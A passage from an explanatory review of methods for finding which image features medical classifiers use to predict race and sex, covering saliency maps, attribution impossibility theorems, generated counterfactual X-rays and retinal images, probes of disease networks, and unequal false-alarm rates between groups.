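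The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend various dog classifiers for use. Without any explanation, people gave the tampered classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5. Saliency maps lowered the median to 3, which was not low enough to count as a rejection, even when the team had warned people about possible spurious cues. Only one group rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. That group had received the warning and used a method that tests for a concept the user supplies, which helps only if the user knows which concept to test.

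*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious cues. Studies like these can determine whether explanations detect a planted cue because they have networks with and without it. Nobody has such a pair of networks for race. The candidate cues for race that have not yet been ruled out, such as contrast and projection geometry, also resemble the blur more than the initials.

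### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

For disease, researchers can also judge a map by comparing it with the area a radiologist would point to, as Saporta and colleagues did in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a later collection of such tests, distinguishes alignment, which is agreement with the region people have marked, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the network uses.

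*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. On 520 findings in Stanford X-rays, it did so 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. When radiologists marked the single most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

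The results varied between hospitals and diseases. Across all the outlined findings from two Vietnamese hospitals, the rates were 32.7% for the DenseNet and 22.4% for the transformer. On X-rays from the hospital that had supplied the training data, the DenseNet's maps located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, but its rate for all findings was 48.7%. The heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so it is easy to locate on a map with 49 cells.

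Older comparisons support the same conclusion. *SHAMSUL* (2023) tested four methods against expert outlines on chest X-rays and found their overall performance unsatisfactory. None could pick out lung lesions. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye tracking to compare Grad-CAM maps with where radiologists looked. The similarity was between 0.19 and 0.44, depending on the version, compared with 0.63 between radiologists.

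Maps can do much better on some tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the peak of the map fell on the tumour in 91% of cases. The study also reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% without the maps to 99.9% with them. However, they read every scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the scan a second time.

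A saliency map may align poorly with a radiologist's outline because the map misrepresents the network, or because the network really uses something outside the outline. For example, a network might recognise collapsed lungs by the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat them. An accurate map would then highlight the tube instead of the area the radiologist outlined. The outline alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

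### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) establishes a mathematical limit for a popular family of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the widely used SHAP method have both properties.

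An example with a single feature shows the problem. Suppose an image's overall brightness is 0.6 and the baseline is 0. Network A's score rises from 0 to 0.3 by the time brightness reaches 0.4, then stays there. Network B's score is 0 until brightness reaches 0.5, then climbs steeply, passing 0.3 at a brightness of 0.6. Both networks score the image 0.3 higher than the baseline, so by completeness the contribution of brightness is 0.3 in both cases. Yet changing the brightness from 0.55 to 0.65 doesn't change network A's score and triples network B's, from 0.15 to 0.45.

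The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to know whether a network is sensitive to changes in some feature within a certain range of its present value, and relies only on the contribution that the method gives. The user's test has a sensitivity (the chance of flagging a network that is sensitive to the feature) and a specificity (the chance of clearing a network that is not). For any complete and linear method, the values that the user can guarantee satisfy

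sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the score.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. A black baseline normally does.
- The possible networks must be varied enough to include functions made of straight pieces that behave one way near the image and another way further off. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but purely linear models don't.
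- The guarantee has to cover every network in the class. The theorem does not say that a method fails on any particular trained network.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties. Plain gradients are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Grad-CAM isn't complete either, so the theorem isn't evidence for or against the maps in the race study.

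Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether these failures occur in networks produced by ordinary training. They trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets, then compared each method's output with what happened when they varied the features directly. On tabular data, plain gradients and some other local methods could beat SHAP and integrated gradients. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, and nobody expects one pixel to decide a diagnosis. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features, and so to regions of an image.

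The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs. To test whether race predictions depend on contrast, for example, a researcher can change the contrast and record the scores.

### When experts have nothing to compare a map with

Clinicians often judge saliency maps by whether they look sensible. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 maps from correctly classified images. Of these, 95% at least partly matched the expected site of the abnormality, and 9% showed the network responding to visible artefacts. This check works because the reviewers know where a lung abnormality should be, so they can spot and investigate a map that highlights a text marker or an empty corner.

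Radiologists know of no sign of race on a medical image, so they cannot outline the area a saliency map should highlight or judge whether a map is correct. When Banerjee's radiologists found no pattern, the cue might have been spread across the image, the maps might have been wrong, or the pattern might have been one that radiologists have never learned to see.

Experts are also good at explaining whatever a saliency map highlights. If the maps had consistently highlighted the ribs, someone could have cited bone density. They could have cited body build for the edges of the chest, or positioning for the area near the collarbones. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias even for everyday photographs, where people know what the object is. The danger is greater when any region can be plausibly explained and no one knows the right answer.

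Saliency maps for sex are easier to interpret on chest X-rays, because a map that highlights breast tissue agrees with known anatomy. But the retinal maps are hard to interpret for the same reason as the maps for race. The three ophthalmologists could recognise an optic disc, but they couldn't judge whether it was a sensible place to look for a patient's sex.

### What maps are good for

Saliency maps are most useful when the cue is in one place and people can recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an explanation revealed that a network was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. A text marker on an X-ray and a ruler beside a skin lesion are similar cues. Checking a few hundred maps for such cues takes little effort, and covering the marker and rerunning the network shows whether it matters. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a network that detected hip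 fractures partly by recognising the type of scanner, a cue that a map cannot locate.

The saliency maps in the race study showed no consistent region. Together with the tests that blanked out one square at a time, this result makes a single printed marker or device an unlikely explanation. It is much weaker evidence against contrast, geometry or a combination of small anatomical differences.

Maps can also suggest hypotheses to test. Delavari and colleagues used them to propose ways that male and female retinas differ. The team then measured the proposed differences in photographs that the network had not been trained on, so the maps did not need to be right.

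## Testing explanations with altered images and measured features

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image, altered so that a network changes its prediction. A saliency map of a retina can highlight the optic disc, but comparing the original image with its counterfactual can show the disc getting darker or larger. Researchers can then measure that specific feature in other patients, or change it alone to see whether the prediction changes.

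### How to make a counterfactual image

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, which deals with retinal images, defines a counterfactual as an artificial image with "minimal, realistic and meaningful changes" that alter the classifier's decision. The simplest method produces minimal changes, but often not realistic or meaningful ones. It treats the pixels as adjustable numbers and leaves the trained network as it is. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and S the network's score for the new label, a program looks for the x′ that minimises

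−ln S(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the new label. The second term, the sum of the squared pixel changes, keeps the image close to the original. λ sets the balance between them.

People often can't see what such a program has changed. Suppose a network multiplies each of an image's 50,176 pixels (224 × 224) by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and converts the sum to a score. Changing every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, in whichever direction increases the sum, raises it by about 5. That can raise the score from 0.08 to 0.92 without visibly changing the image.

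A generator helps to keep the changes realistic. This is a second network that turns a list of numbers, its internal code z, into an image G(z). Once it has learned to produce convincing X-rays, the program can search through codes instead of pixels:

−ln S(G(z′)) + λ‖z′ − z‖²

Here z is the code that reproduces the original image. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes several versions of this idea. In one, the user chooses the score the altered image should reach, so a series of images can show the gradual change from one label to the other. Newer versions produce sharper images by using diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in small steps.

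Another kind of counterfactual starts from the patient rather than the classifier. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* describes a generator that infers the hidden causes of an X-ray, changes one variable, such as age, sex or diagnosis, and generates the image that would result. Its designers have to specify which variables affect which others. To show the same patient with a different race, they would have to decide beforehand whether race affects the bones, the place of care or both, which is what researchers want to find out.

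### Why the change may not come from the classifier

A generator learns which features tend to occur together. Suppose the bedside X-rays in its training data usually have high collarbones, monitoring wires and a dark background. Even if a race classifier responds only to the collarbones, a generator that raises them may also add wires and darken the background, because these features rarely appear separately in its training data. A viewer would notice three changes and couldn't tell which one affected the classifier.

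The generator can also make a cue undetectable. For example, if the classifier relies on grain but the generated images are slightly smoother than real X-rays, no code will produce the change in grain that would show this.

The result also depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose that either removing a printed marker or slightly brightening the whole image would change a classifier's answer. Removing the marker changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the squared changes sum to 25. Brightening the image changes all 50,176 pixels by 0.05 each, so the squared changes sum to about 125. A program that minimises this sum will remove the marker. If it minimised the largest change to any single pixel instead, it would brighten the image.

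Researchers can check for some of these problems by passing an image through the generator without altering the image's latent code, to see whether reproduction alone changes the classifier's score. They can also repeat the search with a different generator, or show the altered images to a second classifier trained on the same data. If only the original classifier's score changes, the alteration probably exploits a quirk of that classifier. Editing the original image with ordinary software avoids changes introduced by the generator, but researchers must first choose a feature to test.

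### What experts saw in altered chest X-rays

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a generator to find features that nobody had proposed. They trained a classifier to distinguish Black patients from everyone else in the Boston X-rays, and it reached an AUC of 0.96. They then trained a generator, StylEx, to reproduce each X-ray without changing the classifier's score, which encourages the generator to represent whatever the classifier uses.

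This generator makes each image from a code of thousands of numbers. The team raised and lowered these numbers one at a time and kept those that often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15. Each number they kept controls an "attribute", which people can inspect by switching between two versions of an image. A panel of engineers, clinicians and social scientists discussed what the attributes showed and why they might help the classifier.

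The method worked on some cases with known answers. For a classifier of abnormal chest X-rays, one attribute enlarged the heart in the images. The method also exposed a shortcut in photographs of the outside of the eye, where thicker eyeliner made a classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin. The panel attributed this to women wearing more eye make-up and more often having low haemoglobin.

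The team reports three attributes for race.

| Change to the X-ray | Effect on the prediction | Causes the panel considered |
|---|---|---|
| Bones stand out more | More likely to be "Black" | Denser bones, perhaps because of nutrition or environment |
| Upper lungs are larger | Less likely to be "Black" | Chronic lung disease, smoking and other exposures, unequal access to diagnosis |
| Collarbones are higher relative to the lungs | Less likely to be "Black" | Beam direction, curvature of the spine |

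High collarbones are typical of bedside images. The panel had expected more bedside images of Black patients, who are more often admitted to hospital in the United States. The Boston data showed the opposite, with the beam travelling from front to back in 75.9% of White patients' images and 68.9% of Black patients'. In a shorter account with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report that this difference matches the direction of the attribute. But the difference is small. A network that recognised beam direction perfectly and used nothing else to predict race would have an AUC of about 0.54.

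Density may not explain why the bones stand out, because lower tube voltage has the same effect. The panel itself warned against treating a difference in density as biological, since living conditions could have caused it.

For the lungs, Lang and colleagues cite studies that found less chronic lung disease among Black people, and another that found less screening for it. Less screening could explain a gap in recorded diagnoses, but it would not directly make lungs look smaller in the images. It could affect the images only indirectly, for example by changing who gets treatment or who comes for an X-ray.

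These results are more informative than a saliency map, because the team changed the images and the classifier's output changed. The results don't show how much of the AUC of 0.96 depends on the three attributes, or whether the generator also changed something else. The experts could not describe some of the changes, and one expert in each field had chosen the attributes for discussion partly because they looked clear and plausible. The published list therefore favours cues that people can already describe. Lang and colleagues present their explanations as hypotheses for further research.

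### From pictures to measurements

Delavari and colleagues went further and measured the features that their explanatory images suggested. They used 4,746 photographs of healthy retinas, from a public collection and a Vancouver hospital, to develop a network that predicts sex. To examine the network, they made saliency maps by multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, whose output hardly changed when Adebayo's team randomised a network's weights. They also made a kind of counterfactual, using a program to alter photographs to maximise the network's "male" or "female" output.

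The "male" versions gained thick structures resembling blood vessels and their optic discs became sharper, while the discs in the "female" versions faded. The team made 14 measurable predictions from these impressions, such as that men have more vessel branches and a darker ring around the optic disc.

The researchers tested all 14 features on 100 photographs that they had not used to develop the network. The paper's text counts nine significant results, but its table contains ten. The researchers retested nine features on another 400 photographs and confirmed five. The table gives the difference between the averages for men and women in standard deviations.

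| Prediction | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| More junctions and end points of vessels in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| More vessel area in the upper quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
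| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| More vessel area in the whole photograph in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the centre of vision in women | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | no |
| More vessel area in the lower quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | no |

### Why the second set of photographs matters

Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the groups were really the same. The more differences they test, the more likely it is that some will pass by luck. For m independent tests of differences that don't exist, the chance of at least one false positive is

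1 − 0.95ᵐ

If none of the effects were real, 14 independent tests at a 0.05 threshold would have a 51% chance of producing at least one false finding. Delavari and colleagues corrected for multiple tests in the second round with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. With nine tests, the smallest p-value is multiplied by 9 and the next by 4.5. If only findings with adjusted values below 0.05 are accepted, the expected proportion of false ones among them stays at about 5%.

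Measuring features in new photographs also prevents a circular argument. Suppose the men in the training photographs happened to have darker rings around their optic discs. The network would learn this, the altered images would show it, and measuring the training photographs would confirm it, even if men in general did not have darker rings.

The differences shrank in the second round partly because of how the team had selected them. With 50 men and 50 women, a difference had to reach about 0.33 standard deviations to pass the first round. None of the confirmed differences was that large in the second round, so chance had probably helped each one pass. The drop from 1.07 to 0.27 for vessel branches is too large for chance alone to explain, and the two sets of photographs may have differed in some other way.

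The five confirmations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Branches, junctions and total length all describe the same network of vessels, so there may be only two findings: men's visible vessels are slightly more extensive, and the ring around the disc is slightly darker. The published p-values match a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it checks for a difference in only one direction. Under a two-sided test, total length and the upper-quarter vessel area would have missed the threshold. All 500 photographs came from the Vancouver hospital, so results might differ at another hospital.

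### How much the confirmed features could explain

By the earlier formula for weak cues, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.58. If all five confirmed features were independent, their combined AUC would be 0.65. If they really reflect only two findings, it would be about 0.61.

The team's network had an AUC of 0.728 on photographs from the Vancouver hospital and 0.658 on the public collection, far below the 0.97 in the study by Poplin's team. A small training set is the likely reason. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, also reached at most 0.72 with about 2,500 photographs. A network with an AUC of 0.97 must be extracting much more information, and pictures made with a weaker network can't show what that information is.

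It is also unclear whether even the weaker network used the confirmed features. The altered images showed thicker vessels, but none of the 14 predictions was about vessel width. The network could be responding to width and not to the number of branches, even if men have more branches. The measurements showed how men and women differ, but nobody had tested whether changing those features would change the network's score.

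Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the features to people. Twenty-six ophthalmologists looked at pairs of photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, and picked the man. They were right 51.6% of the time, close to chance. After about 15 minutes of training, their accuracy rose to 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%.

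Because the task used pairs, these percentages can be compared directly with an AUC. People's accuracy was equivalent to an AUC of 0.66, slightly higher than the confirmed features should allow. They may have picked up other cues during training, which consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with immediate feedback. A comparison group that had the feedback but not the presentation would have shown how much the named features helped.

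The team points out that people did about as well as the network. This is consistent with people having learned all the cues the network used, but the two could also be equally accurate while using different cues. If they used the same cues, they should tend to make mistakes on the same pairs.

In a later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) predicted sex in patients with diabetic eye disease, with an AUC of up to 0.75. Saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but the team did not measure specific features in those regions. They suggest that the disease may take different forms in the two sexes, but acknowledge that the maps don't identify the features involved.

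### Starting from features that doctors can measure

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) used measured features instead of a neural network. They took 39 measurements from the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women, all healthy and mostly in their twenties. The measurements included the angles between vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at eight spots around it.

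Twenty-five of the 39 measured features differed significantly between men and women, when chance alone would produce about two. However, 22 of the 25 are measures of colour, and colours at neighbouring spots in one photograph tend to vary together. A single accidental difference in colour could therefore appear in many of these measures, and the team had no second group of people in which to check the result.

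A weighted sum of seven measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779, which the abstract wrongly reports as an accuracy of 77.9%. The team predicted each person's sex using data from the other 111. Even so, the AUC would be too high if they had chosen the seven measurements using all 112 people.

Men's retinas were redder, which Yamashita and colleagues attribute to the large vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, showing through more clearly. Lang and colleagues found the same pattern by altering retinal images. Making the choroidal vessels more visible made the classifier more likely to predict "male". They say earlier research had suggested the opposite, and suspect a peculiarity of the British data, such as differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation. Yamashita's Japanese result makes a peculiarity of one dataset less likely. The two results could still share a cause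 such as eye size, since the men in Yamashita's study had eyes almost a millimetre longer than the women's.

A later study, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, cites an accuracy of 80.4% for this approach in a Japanese population aged 40 and over. It concludes that the known measurements are not enough to match a neural network.

In a published reply to Yamashita's paper under the same title, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) reported that they had trained a network that identified sex with 82.9% accuracy on UK Biobank photographs. By covering parts of the photographs and then looking through hundreds of them, they also identified the angles between vessels as a difference between the sexes. They found no difference in colour, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. Their result shows that a network can predict sex fairly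 accurately without relying on the redness of men's retinas, but a network trained on untreated photographs could still use it.

Dieck and colleagues also tried to teach people the vessel angles with an online quiz, but the 210 participants averaged only 54% on the test images. Delavari's volunteers scored 65.9% on the easier task of comparing two photographs, which corresponds to about 61% on single images, still above the quiz average. The quiz participants' confidence in an image did not correlate significantly with the network's. They conclude that the network uses additional features that remain unknown.

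Their most useful experiment tested whether the network was detecting a pattern in the light-sensitive cells left by switched-off X chromosomes. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which the team thought might create such a pattern. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the team rejected the idea.

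Checking how the network behaves when the proposed cue is missing is a better test than showing that men and women differ. The cue could still have made a small contribution, since other cues might have been enough to keep the answer at "female". Comparing the network's scores as well as its final answers would have made the test more sensitive.

### Describing the difference in words

*RadDiff* automates the search for differences between two sets of X-rays. It draws 20 images from each set, has one AI model write a report on each image, and asks another to propose differences. A third model then scores every proposal c on the full sets A and B:

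score(c) = average match between c and the images in A − average match between c and the images in B

The best proposals go into another round, in which the system also enlarges the relevant parts of the images. Its top description was right 47% of the time overall, but only 23% of the time on the hardest test cases. An earlier general-purpose system was right 2% of the time overall.

From the experiment described earlier comparing White and Asian patients, the paper concluded that "non-biological confounders" such as ports and breathing tubes largely drive the classifier's predictions. The White set also had more fluid around the lungs, while seven of the ten main differences for the Asian set amounted to normal findings. The list was not entirely consistent, because it included both a small collapsed lung and the absence of one.

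The scoring formula does not include how the classifier would respond if a port were removed from the image. The models also describe images in the language of radiology reports, which mention ports and fluid but rarely image contrast or grain. A method like this is likely to find medical devices even if the classifier relies on something less visible.

Keeping only the images that a classifier labels with more than 95% confidence makes sense for studying it, because its cues should be most obvious there. But this also exaggerates anything correlated with those cues. If the classifier partly recognised White patients by signs of age, the images it confidently labelled White would include more old people, and so more of the illnesses and devices that come with age.

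One reason to suspect this is that the same paper found overinflated lungs in older COVID-19 patients when it compared them with younger ones, just as it did in the White set. The team balanced the groups by age and sex when it compared people who survived pneumonia with people who died, but it did not balance the images used to train the race classifier in this way. Repeating the race comparison with patients of the same age would show how many of the differences remain.

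The paper also links the normal findings in Asian patients to underdiagnosis, and a caption states that the classifier underdiagnoses these patients. But the classifier predicted race, not disease, and the Asian patients in the sample may have been healthier.

### Changing only the proposed feature

To connect a difference between groups with a network's prediction, researchers have to change that difference alone and measure the response. The darker ring around men's optic discs would be a good place to start. In the 400 photographs, its average brightness was 0.669 in men and 0.682 in women, on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could darken the ring by 0.013 in photographs of women, blend the edges, leave the rest alone and run the network on both versions. The result would be the share of the gap between the sexes that the ring accounts for:

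share = (average score of edited women − average score of unedited women) / (average score of men − average score of unedited women)

If the network's "male" score averaged 0.40 for women and 0.60 for men, and darkening the ring raised the women's average to 0.41, the ring would account for 5% of the gap. The researcher should also darken an area of the same size elsewhere on the retina. If that had the same effect, the network would be responding to darkness in general, or to the editing.

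Since one cue can stand in for another, the researcher would need to edit several features together as well as separately.

Vessel branches are harder to edit in isolation, because adding branches also darkens the photograph and covers more of the retina. Researchers could instead compare men and women with the same number of branches and see whether the gap in the model's scores narrows. This requires no artificial images, but matching people on branches also makes them more alike in anything correlated with branches, such as eye size.

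Software can easily change the contrast of a chest X-ray or paint over a port, but raising the collarbones convincingly is much harder. Researchers could calculate artificial X-rays from a CT scan, which records the body in three dimensions. They could then move the simulated X-ray tube from behind the patient to the front, without changing the patient, and compare the network's scores for race. Any difference would have to come from the projection. However, because the patient was lying down for the scan, the experiment would miss the way people's shoulders move when they stand.

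## What is stored in the network and what its diagnoses use

Researchers trained most of the networks discussed so far to predict race or sex, but hospitals want networks that find disease. We cannot tell from a race classifier's AUC of 0.97 whether a disease classifier's output depends on race.

A protected attribute can be learnable, readable or used, and these are easy to confuse. It is learnable if someone can train a network to predict it from the images. It is readable if a simple classifier can recover it from the internal features of a network trained for something else, such as finding pneumonia. It is used if changing the network's information about it would change the diagnoses. Gichoya's team showed that race is learnable. The fairness concern is that diagnoses might use it. Most research on diagnostic networks has measured whether it is readable, because that takes little more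 than a trained network and labelled images.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features. Researchers take a finished diagnostic network, freeze its parameters, remove the prediction layer and train a new one to predict race. The new layer works like the old one, on the same features h₁ to hₙ, but has its own weights:

race score = σ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + c)

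The probe's success shows that some set of weights v separates the racial groups. The diagnosis depends on the weights of the original prediction layer, which the probe neither uses nor changes.

A network can store a patient's race without using it in the diagnosis. Suppose a network has two features, h₁ = D + R and h₂ = D − R, where D is 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the rest, and R is 1 for one racial group and −1 for the other. A probe that subtracts h₂ from h₁ gets 2R, which identifies race perfectly. The prediction layer adds the two features and gets 2D. The diagnosis therefore uses both features, and both vary with race, but R cancels out and has no effect on the diagnosis.

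Glocker and colleagues made the same argument with colours and shapes. They compared a probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. The sensitivity is perfect because, if disease scores tend to be higher in one racial group, the disease weights can serve as a crude race classifier, and a well-trained probe should do at least as well. A probe that failed completely would therefore be good evidence that the diagnoses do not depend on race, but a successful probe does not show whether they do.

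### What probes found in disease networks

Gichoya's team predicted patients' race from the features of a network trained to detect disease, and concluded that such networks were at risk of using race in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on the same Stanford patients and also applied it to networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays.

| Network that supplied the features | White | Asian | Black |
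|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network was not trained on any X-rays, yet its features predicted race as well as those of the disease networks. General features describing edges, shading and texture are apparently enough for an AUC of 0.78. Even random weights preserve some of the information. A score at this level is therefore better evidence of what the images contain than of what a network learned from them.

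In a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, a probe of their foundation model also identified Black patients in Boston X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They suggest that this encoding could explain why the model missed disease more often in some groups. But the photograph network reached 0.78 at Stanford without any training on X-rays, so an AUC of this size does not show that the foundation model had learned to represent race.

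Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for race averaged about 0.17 higher than the probes', and its diagnoses were about as accurate as those of the network trained only on disease. A network trained only on disease therefore holds much less accessible information about race than it could. In the jointly trained network, the features varied with disease along one main direction and with race along others, much as in the two-feature example.

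They found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, but scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed differently in Black and White patients. Even after the team balanced the test images for race, age and how common the disease was, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients' X-rays and 78% in White patients'. The images or the labels differ between these groups in some way that the team didn't identify.

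*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, compared the disease network with a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. It tested whether racial groups and the sexes differed along the three directions in which each network's features varied most. Ten of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in the foundation model, against four in the disease network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also did 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting effusion in Black patients than their average over all groups. But these classifiers were less accurate than the disease network for everyone, and the study compared only one model of each kind, so it can't establish whether the stronger encoding of race and sex caused the gap for Black patients.

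In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the training settings and the method for reducing bias. They measured how well a probe could read an attribute from each network and how much the network's rate of missed disease differed between groups. Across five combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between these measures ranged from 0.59 (collapsed lung and sex) to 0.82 (the "no finding" label and age).

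According to the study's abstract, "medical imaging AI leverages demographic shortcuts in disease classification", although the text notes that a network may encode an attribute without using it. The correlation makes it more likely that the networks use the attribute, but a training setting that affected both the features and the error rates would also produce the correlation. Several methods of correcting the networks closed the gaps in Boston without much loss of accuracy. But at other hospitals, the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair than the others in five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute.

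### Why an AUC of 0.64 does not contradict 0.97

Sutariya and Petersen probed disease networks for race and got an AUC of only 0.64. They trained the layers to detect disease, froze them, and then trained only the last layer to predict race, so the probe could not use any information that the earlier layers had discarded. In the original race classifiers, training adjusted every layer to make race easier to predict. The two experiments therefore measured different things, and the lower AUC is not a failure to replicate the original result.

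The patients also differed. Sutariya and Petersen kept one image per patient, included Hispanic patients as a fourth group, and chose their Boston test images so that each disease was about equally common in every group. A probe could therefore gain little from differences in disease between groups. Several of these choices probably also help explain why their result is lower than the 0.78 that Glocker's team obtained with the same network design.

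Their main experiment tested whether hiding the area around the lungs would remove the information. Besides the cropping described earlier, they tried masking, which blanked out everything beyond a margin around the lungs.

| Images | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Disease, Boston | Disease, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
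| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping reduces the encoding of race with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. The Boston results don't support the claim about race, since probes there could predict race just as well after cropping. Only the score at Stanford fell, and the team measured it with probes trained in Boston. Cropping may have left plenty of information about race in the Stanford features, but in a form that the Boston probe could not detect. A new probe trained on Stanford patients would show whether that information remained.

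The masking results also show that a probe's score can be a poor guide to whether diagnoses use race. At Stanford, masking lowered the probe's score for race more than cropping did, but the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.079 with masking and 0.078 without it. Cropping reduced the difference to 0.068.

### Equal AUCs and unequal errors

Another way to look for signs that a network uses a protected attribute is to compare its diagnoses between groups. A network that outputs a score needs a threshold above which an image counts as positive, and hospitals normally apply the same threshold to everyone. Suppose that in group A, healthy people's scores average 0 and sick people's average 1.5, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is 0.3 higher. The network separates sick from healthy people equally well in both groups,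 with an AUC of 0.86. But with a threshold of 0.8, it raises a false alarm for 21% of healthy people in group A and 31% in group B, and it detects 76% of sick people in group A and 84% in group B.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues showed in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) that real networks mostly follow this pattern. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of nine public networks and 13 findings, and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. None of the classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, but the false alarm rate differed significantly between groups for 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the typical Boston classifier, the highest and lowest group rates differed by 12 percentage points.

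Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease, as expected from the example. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and detected 50% of their findings, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. When the team pooled the hospitals, 40 classifiers did show a significant racial difference in AUC. This may reflect differences between the two hospitals, since the racial groups were split differently between them.

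Comparing AUCs within racial groups cannot show that the classifiers ignore race, because it cannot detect a shortcut that shifts every score in a group by the same amount. If a network recognised members of group B and added 0.3 to each of their scores, it would be using race directly, but the AUC within each group would not change.

The same shift could also arise without any use of race. One group may be older, have more other diseases, or more often have X-rays taken in bed, and any of these could raise its scores. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band whose X-rays had the same beam direction, the false alarm rates still differed significantly between groups for 88 of the 117 classifiers. Age and beam direction therefore do not fully explain the differences, but severity of illness and many other factors still could.

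The difference, whatever its cause, doesn't require a network that has learned to represent race. It appeared for all 13 findings when the features came from a network with random weights. Training a network on equal numbers of images from each racial category did not remove it. The study's practical advice is to examine the threshold before retraining anything. Lotter reduced a racial gap by setting a separate threshold for each beam direction. Adjusting thresholds is useful to a hospital because it corrects the errors, but it doesn't explain why they occur.

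The lack of a significant difference in AUC also does not prove that the groups' AUCs were equal. In the typical Boston classifier, the best and worst groups differed by 0.060, but a difference had to exceed about 0.082 to be statistically significant, even before the team corrected for the number of classifiers.

### Concept erasure

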